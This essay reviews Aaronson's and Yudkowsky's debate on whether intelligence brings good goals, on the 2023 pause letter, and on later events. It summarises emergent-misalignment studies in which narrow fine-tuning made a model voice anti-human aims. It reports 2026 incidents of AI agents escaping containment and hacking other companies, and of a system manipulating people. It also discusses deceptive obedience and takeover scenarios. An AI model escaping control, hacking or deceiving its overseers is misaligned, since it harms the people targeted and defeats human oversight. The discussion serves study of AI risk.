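Aaronson's better argument drew on AI systems that already existed. He asked what ChatGPT's goal was, and noted that one could say it was to be friendly and helpful, or to predict the next token, "or both, or neither". Future AIs might also have partial or changeable goals, and an AI with no overriding goal has less reason to turn the whole planet into one thing.

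The computer scientist Boaz Barak supported Aaronson in comment 7. Barak saw no reason to expect a superintelligence to pursue a single goal, since even the AIs of the day didn't. He added that if AIs did stick to whatever objective their makers gave them, reducing the risk would be much easier. He also doubted that an AI could fake obedience perfectly until the moment to strike, when image classifiers still made embarrassing mistakes after a decade of training on vast amounts of data. But an AI would only have to deceive well enough to fool the people checking it. Another commenter, raginrayguns, found no comfort in an AI without a fixed goal, citing the Martians in Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, who may or may not blow up the Earth for more or less aesthetic reasons.

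Aaronson's last premise was moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. He wrote that if an AI's goals included "the pursuit and application of wisdom", he was enough of a realist to think it would not harvest the iron in our blood for paperclips. That condition gives the AI a good goal at the outset. Without it, he would need the stronger view that understanding what is right motivates any mind. The LessWrong page calls this view "universalist moral internalism" and says that nobody familiar with the more advanced arguments is known to still defend it. Even if moral truths exist, a paperclip maximizer never has to consult them, because it only has to work out the factual question of which action leads to more paperclips.

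### Yudkowsky's reply

Aaronson found it hard to believe that an AI could master moral philosophy in order to deceive people and never use it to question its own paperclip directive. He allowed that this was possible, but wrote, "I deny that it's trivial." Yudkowsky replied in comment 20 that all the evidence came from humans, who share most of their emotions and desires, examine themselves from similar angles and lately share much of their culture. Intelligence might well change an alien's motives within the alien's own frame of reference without bringing them any closer to ours. He said that the paperclip maximizer does reflect on itself, but that reflection has "multiple fixpoints", or stable end states, and the one this AI reaches from its starting point isn't friendly.

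A fixpoint here is a set of goals that a mind would leave unchanged after judging it by those same goals. The LessWrong page, which Yudkowsky recommended to Aaronson, illustrates this with Gandhi. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to murder people, because he can foresee the murders and doesn't want them now. A paperclip maximizer would refuse a pill that made it kind for the same reason, because a kind machine would make fewer paperclips. Both sets of goals are fixpoints, and greater intelligence would only help Gandhi or the maximizer see what the pill would do.

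In comment 23, Aaronson repeated that he had never denied that paperclip maximizers exist among the possible designs. His claim was only about the minds that people would probably build, or could build at all. He expected those to be more like GPT, learning about the world and about what they ought to do in it "as part of the same package". He left it to Yudkowsky to decide whether this meant rejecting the strong form of the thesis, or whether the view Aaronson rejected needed a new name.

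Aaronson acknowledged that his evidence came from humans, and from himself in particular, since he was introspecting and blogging rather than proving theorems or running experiments. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much anyone could learn about future AIs by sitting and thinking, and he was "a few orders of magnitude more pessimistic" about this than Yudkowsky. He had told Filan much the same thing, comparing reasoning about an arbitrarily powerful mind to theology, though he said he did not mean this as an insult.

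Yudkowsky conceded very little by allowing that intelligence can change a mind's motives, because he had never needed to deny it. Aaronson conceded much more. If we can learn almost nothing about future AIs from armchair reasoning, then we can learn almost nothing about them from his own reasoning about the abolition of slavery and the Second World War. He kept a reasonable prediction about how companies will build AI. The Gandhi's pill argument applies only to a mind whose goal is definite enough to defend, and nobody had shown that GPT had such a goal. But an AI can learn what humans think it ought to do, along with everything else it learns, without wanting to do it.

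Yudkowsky returned to the post in May 2023 on the EconTalk episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI*, where he spent about eight minutes discussing Aaronson's argument with the host, Russ Roberts. Ted, the listener who told Aaronson about the episode, thought Yudkowsky hadn't summarized the argument quite fairly, perhaps for lack of time.

Aaronson and Yudkowsky spoke on a podcast later that year, and Aaronson published the transcript in *Will AI Destroy Us?* By then they disagreed less about how AI gets its goals than about what follows from that. Yudkowsky said that AIs are "grown more than built", so he too no longer pictured an engineer typing in a goal. He concluded that we would end up with something smarter than humanity "whose preferences we could not shape". Aaronson called himself "pretty agnostic" about what an AI would want. He said it might want to replace us with something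 better, keep us as pets or go on helping us like a more powerful ChatGPT. This position is more cautious than the Pretty Large Angle Thesis and fits better with what he had told Yudkowsky about armchairs.

### A mind that knows everything

In the comments on the March post, hnau asked why a mind that understood literally everything, and needed nothing from us, should be even slightly compatible with human values. Aaronson answered with another question. If such a mind concluded that he shouldn't exist, shouldn't he want not to exist, or at least "want to want" it? Hnau replied that if the universe didn't care about him, so much the worse for the universe, and he would resist.

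Aaronson called this a sleight of hand. He wrote that there may be no ultimate reason for any of us to exist, but there is no reason for us *not* to exist either. His hypothetical mind knows everything and concludes that you positively should not exist, and he asked how you could call it wrong without denying that it knows everything. He disliked the romantic picture of the Warsaw ghetto fighters as resisting a death sentence justified by science and reason. He described the process that condemned them as just "schoolyard bullying scaled up by a factor of trillions", and as far from reason as anything could be.

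Aaronson is right about the Nazis, but his hypothetical assumes that a superintelligence would kill people because it had judged them. TGGP replied that an AI could have a use for our atoms and kill us without malice, just as humans wiped out many species by taking their habitats. The LessWrong page makes the same point about the paperclip maximizer, which never considers whether its victims' lives have value. An all-knowing AI could therefore agree with Aaronson's moral philosophy and still kill people for their atoms.

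### How much effort it takes to separate them

In the March post, Aaronson also made the testable claim that when high intelligence goes with strange goals, "there was normally some effort spent prying them apart." Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that the effort can be small. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant inserts security holes into the code without telling the user. None of the examples mentioned ethics or politics. Yet on a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The same kind of training did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

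Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the causes. They varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well and stay better behaved elsewhere, and found no strong case of this. They also recorded the models' internal activity on the test questions before the harmful training, and could use it to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The damage therefore seems to be uneven partly because of what the model was like beforehand.

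These results partly fit Aaronson's view. The model's bad habits emerged together, much as he expected a model's knowledge and its sense of what it ought to do to develop together. It also became villainous in a recognizably human way, rather than pursuing an alien goal such as making paperclips. But a fairly small number of bad examples was enough to undo the model's good behaviour, and those examples didn't mention the goals that emerged. If someone can do this by accident, the "effort" that Aaronson says is normally needed to separate intelligence from good goals offers little protection.

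These experiments change a model's training but leave its general ability roughly unchanged, so they can't show whether a more intelligent model would have better goals. They are also a poor guide to superintelligence, because the models learned from human writing, in which people who secretly sabotage their customers tend to be bad in other ways too. A system that learned mainly by trial and error might not pick up that pattern.

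In the second-to-last comment on Aaronson's post, Jeff Starr suggested a more direct test, which was to train GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same data and see whether the more capable one needs less correction to stop it saying hurtful things. If intelligence brings better goals, it should. But it may need less correction just because it is quicker to learn what its trainers want, in which case it would also need less training to become cruel. To distinguish the two explanations, Starr's test would have to include training the models to be cruel and comparing how much training each one needs.

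## Waiting for harm, and the pause letter

A test like Starr's looks for danger inside a model. In *Should GPT Exist?*, Aaronson used a simpler measure, the number of people LLMs had hurt so far. As far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed no one, and the worst harms he could think of were cheating on term papers, emotional distress and future shock. He suggested that wonder and curiosity should outweigh fear until some concrete harm reached, say, "0.001% of what we accept in cars, power saws, and toasters".

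He probably meant the figure loosely, but it is much stricter than it sounds. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and 0.001% of that is 0.4, or one death every two and a half years. Using the worldwide toll of about 1.2 million would raise the threshold to 12 deaths a year. A product that a hundred million people use and that kills one of them every two and a half years is very safe, so crossing this threshold could hardly justify a ban. It would only mean that curiosity no longer automatically outweighs concerns about harm.

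Aaronson also worried about crying wolf. He thought that if people called every rude or confidently wrong answer a "dangerous alignment failure", the public would soon take "AI safety" to mean elitist scolds who wanted to keep a new toy for themselves. He proposed reserving "dangerous alignment failure" for cases in which a model actually harmed someone or helped someone with "propaganda, cheating, or fraud". ChatGPT already met that definition, since he had just listed cheating among its harms. His worry about credibility is reasonable, but it concerns how people should talk about small failures and gives no reason to think large ones are unlikely.

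He also doubted that anyone could ban LLMs by tolerable means. Governments do restrict some peaceful technologies that many people want, such as genetic enhancement and mind-altering drugs, but this takes either force, as in the War on Drugs with its surveillance and prisons, or sustained firings, boycotts and shaming. When people asked what right OpenAI had to release LLMs, he asked what right earlier entrepreneurs had to release the printing press or electric power, and what right anyone had to take AI away now.

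The comparison with drugs fits a ban on using LLMs better than a halt to building bigger ones. People can grow cannabis in a cupboard, but in 2023 only a few companies could afford to train a model larger than GPT-4. The commenter fred pointed out under the March post that the United States had already stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China and Russia.

### A first failure that comes too late

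Waiting for harm works when the first harm is small enough to learn from. In comment 42 on Aaronson's post about the pause letter, Christopher asked whether the first printing press or the first aeroplane had worked. If it hadn't, the inventor fixed it and tried again. Nobody can do that with an AI that destroys everyone when it fails. Christopher compared it to the first nuclear explosion, which some physicists had feared might ignite the atmosphere. They investigated by calculating, using a theory they had good reason to trust, rather than by setting off smaller bombs.

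AI researchers had no such theory in 2023, as Aaronson had complained, so they had to rely on experiments. Counting injuries is a sensible way to track harms that build up gradually, like scams, but it reveals little about the catastrophe that the Orthodox expect, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. Yudkowsky and Aaronson would both have predicted roughly zero deaths from the ChatGPT of February 2023, so the count of zero doesn't favor either man's view.

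### The letter and its four questions

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to publicly and verifiably pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a pause if the labs didn't quickly agree, and wanted the labs and outside experts to spend the time on shared safety protocols. In the letter, it asked whether machines should flood our information channels with "propaganda and untruth", whether we should automate away even the fulfilling jobs, and whether we should risk losing control of civilization. A commenter, starspawn0, found it odd that the remedies for such concrete fears were so abstract, with no bill for Congress to pass. More than a thousand people had signed by the time Aaronson replied, among them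 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Yudkowsky thought the letter's demands were far too modest. In *TIME* magazine he called for a complete halt until someone solves the alignment problem. He wanted governments to enforce the halt with military strikes on data centres if necessary, and to treat it as more important than preventing nuclear war. He also shared an email from his partner about their daughter losing her first tooth, and the thought that she would not get a chance to grow up. Aaronson, who had a daughter of ten and a son of six, found this moving. But he still saw too many gaps in the story that began with training GPT-5 and ended with his children's deaths, and he could just as easily imagine one in which GPT-5 saved the world.

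Aaronson wrote that extreme caution was "far from absurd" after GPT-4, that advanced AI might eventually need the safeguards we use for nuclear weapons, and that some people inside OpenAI had argued forcefully for going slower. But he had four questions for the letter's signatories before he would join them. He thought the Orthodox could answer all four easily. In comment 5, Alexis Hunt answered them without appealing to extinction, as someone worried about jobs, copyright, biased hiring software and laws that were not ready for AI.

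| Aaronson's question | His answer on behalf of the Orthodox | Hunt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the same reasoning have stopped the printing press, radio or the internet? | No earlier technology could have become to us what we are to orangutans | It covers any technology whose dangers we can foresee and have no rules for |
| Why six months? | Far too short, but better than nothing | Make it 18, long enough to write rules and short enough to force governments to do it |
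| When would it be safe to resume? | When we can explain mathematically why our AIs won't do anything bad | When regulation covers the dangers we can foresee |
| Were you ridiculing GPT until last week? | No, GPT-4 is terrifying because it is so impressive | No |

Hunt's case is coherent, but it mostly supports regulation. If an engineer let an AI check a building's plans and the building collapsed, Hunt would blame the engineer's negligence, not the size of the model. Hunt agreed with Aaronson that scaling was not "a coherent regulatory concern", and doubted that the American government could produce the rules anyway.

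Damian (comment 16) replied more vividly about earlier technologies. He imagined a radio whose inventor has no idea why it works as it does. With ten vacuum tubes it picks up signals from anywhere on Earth, with a hundred it transcribes the thoughts of mammals, and with a thousand it detects something huge thinking in space. Damian would have paused that radio. He objected to a technology that improves very fast, that nobody understands and that its makers can't control even now. GPT in 2023 fitted this description fairly well, though the printing press hardly did.

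Mr_Squiggle pointed out that scientists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, worked out safety guidelines and then relaxed the restrictions. This partly answers Aaronson's fear that a precautionary pause would never end. However, it was an easier case than AI because the scientists were not racing for a huge commercial market.

### Stupid and dangerous

Aaronson cared most about his last question. If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, he asked, shouldn't GPT-5 be smarter and therefore safer, and shouldn't we scale up as fast as possible for safety's sake? When OneAdam12 took this for Aaronson's own opinion, Aaronson replied that he didn't believe any such rule and was only drawing out what the critics' premise implied, "all else being equal".

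But all else is rarely equal. Hans Holander compared LLMs to unreliable aeroplanes that regulators had approved for mass travel. A somewhat better aeroplane can kill more people if many more people fly on it. If a new model makes errors half as often and people rely on it ten times as much, they will face five times as many errors. Damian made a similar point by describing a man trying to build a gun. The man starts with a pillow on a stick, then adds a firework, then a thousand fireworks, which make it very dangerous even though it is still a terrible gun.

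Aaronson granted there were "logically conceivable ways" to hold both views, but they seemed strained to him because taking over infrastructure, swinging an election or designing a virus would be impressive. He suspected that some critics hated what GPT's success did to their worldview and were using any argument they could find against GPT. Several readers told him to let it go. He answered that contempt for LLMs was so dominant in his part of academia that a discussion of safety could not begin until someone had dealt with it.

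His evidence was thinner than his irritation. He named Gary Marcus as a signatory who still belittled GPT. The linguist Emily Bender, who belittled it more, had refused to sign, by Aaronson's own account partly because the letter conceded too much to "fantasies of superintelligence". She was consistent. So were the signatories who turned up in his comments, none of whom ridiculed GPT:

- Jonathan Oppenheim wanted democratic oversight of AI and would have chosen another method, but signed as a tactical decision, much as people vote for a politician they only partly agree with.
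- Mark Gubrud expected no moratorium and wasn't afraid of a model that only completes text. He wanted the public to realise how close superintelligence was, in historical terms.
- Gabriele put AI on a par with nuclear physics and genetic engineering, and defended the six months on the ground that six is more than zero.
- Yevgeny Liokumovich agreed that six months was too short for much progress on alignment, but thought it might be enough for the labs to show that they could stop together while there was money to be made.
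- Alex Olshevsky thought that even a 0.1% chance of a very bad outcome was enough reason to sign.

Liokumovich explained the choice of six months better than the letter had. A six-month pause would let companies and governments plan a longer one knowing that a shorter one had worked. Damian said that nobody should test a sprinkler system for the first time in a burning building. Aaronson, teasing a colleague who had signed the letter, joked that GPT-4 had made academics' papers on the safety of ChatGPT obsolete, and that six months was just long enough to get the next batch into a conference.

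### How likely doom has to be

Aaronson had written that he couldn't see why a story of doom was "obviously 1000x or 1,000,000x likelier" than a story of rescue. Pat replied in comment 4 that doom didn't have to be likelier, since even odds would be enough for Yudkowsky's plan to make sense. Aaronson answered that Yudkowsky's own estimate seemed to be 99% or more, and that he himself didn't see why doom was likelier *at all*. Neither reply addresses Pat's point. Olshevsky imagined an engineer who says that for every story in which his bridge falls down, he can think of another in which it stays up, and no city would let that engineer build the bridge. The case for a pause requires only a real chance of disaster and some prospect that waiting will reduce it.

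Two of Yudkowsky's sympathizers tried to supply the missing reason for expecting doom. Daroc Alden compared goals to arrows in a space with many dimensions, one for each way two goals can differ. Random arrows there nearly always meet at close to a right angle. With 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle is typically about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. A goal that an AI picked up by chance would therefore have almost nothing to do with ours. The mathematics is correct, but training on human writing is not a random draw. As Ilio objected, the same reasoning suggests that LLMs should be bad at tasks nobody trained them for, but they are often good at such tasks.

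The commenter nadbor imagined a program that could check every possible 100-gigabyte file and choose the one that would earn the most money in a year if run on a rented server. He was at least 90% sure that running the chosen file would end in human extinction, because the surest way to maximize almost anything is to take control of everything. No real computer could run this search. He conceded that anything close to it might never exist, but complained that the AI companies were rushing to find out.

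The letter also had opponents. Henry Kautz, in comment 7, called it playing with fire, arguing that a government that started a moratorium would extend it beyond six months and beyond LLMs. He predicted years of "crushing defunding" in America and Europe while China moved ahead. The programmer Eric S. Raymond predicted that rivals would pretend to pause and carry on in secret, so the most paranoid groups would end up with the most powerful AI. Aaronson pointed out that the letter was mainly a request for a few leading labs to stop voluntarily. That makes Kautz's objection less pressing, but Raymond's still applies because a voluntary pause is even easier to cheat on.

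The commenter lewikee suggested letting only researchers use the technology, under government supervision, while work on alignment caught up. Aaronson called the idea "extremely interesting". His only objection was that it wouldn't work, because people would trade access through their friends, insiders would leak what the models could do, and millions would resent the academics who could use them.

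In the end Aaronson neither signed the pause letter nor ruled out signing it. In *Quips are what I've got*, he compared switching between the opposing views to looking at a Necker cube, a line drawing whose front and back faces seem to trade places. Whichever view he chose, people he respected would call him a coward or a monster. He recalled a performance review from his student house at Cornell, which noted that his "clever quips" did nothing to advance the agenda of house meetings. His indecision was honest, but in effect it favored the labs, because they were going to carry on unless enough people objected. Tyson, one of his readers, wrote that the last chance for an easy pause might be that spring, because pausing a technology once people depend on it is like cutting the power.

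### One major human tragedy

Aaronson wrote that "one actual major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might suffice" to change his mind. In comment 50 of the same thread, Ilio raised a possible first case by linking to a report about a Belgian man who had killed himself after weeks of talking about climate change with a chatbot called Eliza, which ran on a smaller model than ChatGPT's. His widow told the newspaper *La Libre* that he would still be alive without the chatbot. Aaronson replied to another part of Ilio's comment and didn't mention the death. Another reader, fred, argued that nobody could know how many suicides chatbots had prevented. That is a fair point about whether chatbots do more harm than good overall, but Aaronson had said that a single tragedy might be enough.

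In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, and said the chatbot had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help. Both sides accepted that he had long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide, but the lawsuit's allegations don't establish that those conversations caused his death. Other American families have filed similar suits.

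Hunt had anticipated this difficulty in comment 5, wondering whether Aaronson paid too much attention to tragedies and not enough to statistics, and predicting that AI would cause "a lot of statistics" but few tragedies that anyone could properly attribute to it. A suicide usually has several causes, so a condition that requires the model to be *the* cause may never be met, however many people die. Aaronson's February threshold is far easier to reach, because a single American death that a court found a chatbot had caused would exceed 0.001% of the country's road deaths for that year.

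The events of 2026 were closer to what the alignment camp had feared. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res (the username of Nate Soares) and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book of the same name. By their account, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. In a similar incident, an Anthropic system manipulated people instead. OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done only at the end of July, and in August the evaluation group METR published an investigation that the three writers read as showing something much worse. They are campaigners, and their descriptions of AI "civilizations" that chose leaders and sacrificed themselves are more colourful than the facts require.

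No deaths have been reported from these incidents, so they don't meet Aaronson's condition, but they do show that he chose it badly. A machine that escapes its makers' control and attacks strangers' computers is much better evidence about the risk of losing control of AI than a suicide is, even though the suicide is far sadder.

### The warning signs arrive

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, published on 15 September, Aaronson (2026) seems to have agreed about the evidence. He recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists like him thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would take over the world without warning. They said we would first see AI agents "breaking out of containment, conspiring with each other to hack websites", and then AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Clay Millennium Problems, and that would be the time to panic. Now the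 agents had broken out, and OpenAI had just solved one of the Millennium Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. He wrote that he still held the sceptical position of 2006, updated for the facts of 2026, and expressed it as three lines of the letter A.

Aaronson had no patience for people who kept asking for more evidence before they would believe in powerful AI. When friends wondered how a Jew could get along with Texan evangelicals who expected him to accept Christ at the Second Coming, he would say that accepting Christ only *after* Christ returned sounded like a great deal. He thought believing in powerful AI after it had solved Navier–Stokes was much the same, and called it "the epistemic bare minimum". He wrote that "you and I were *wrong*" about what the greatest challenge facing civilization in our lifetimes would be, and that Yudkowsky had been right.

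Aaronson conceded only that Yudkowsky was right about which problem would matter most, not about how it will end. He wrote that there was "enormous uncertainty" about the rest of our lives, and that much would depend on how well we direct AI's power towards human flourishing. Yudkowsky expects us to fail. The mistake Aaronson confessed was also mainly an old one, since by February 2023 he was already calling AI a plausible candidate for the central character of the century.

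The sceptics of 2006 were right that warnings would come before any catastrophe. Aaronson's Reform camp had predicted this, and "hold our fire" depended on it. But the sceptics had planned only to panic when the warnings came, and a warning helps only if people have already decided what to do about it.

An exchange under the "Quips" post now counts against Aaronson more than anything in the pause letter. A reader calling himself De Morgan said it was hard to believe both that LLMs were a galactic leap and that they were benign. Aaronson answered that he didn't believe both, and that LLMs were *either* a galactic leap *or* relatively benign. The leap has since happened, so by his own formula LLMs are no longer relatively benign. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, listed a dozen or so that could each have been the result of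 the year in some field. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife had been working towards for as long as he had known her.

Meanwhile, people inside the companies had taken up Liokumovich's concern. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition kept each company from slowing down alone, and that the world still had no tools for slowing everyone down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to pause, but did not ask for a pause itself. In his post of 24 November on the VP≠VNP proofs, Aaronson expresses terror but neither calls for a pause nor argues against one.
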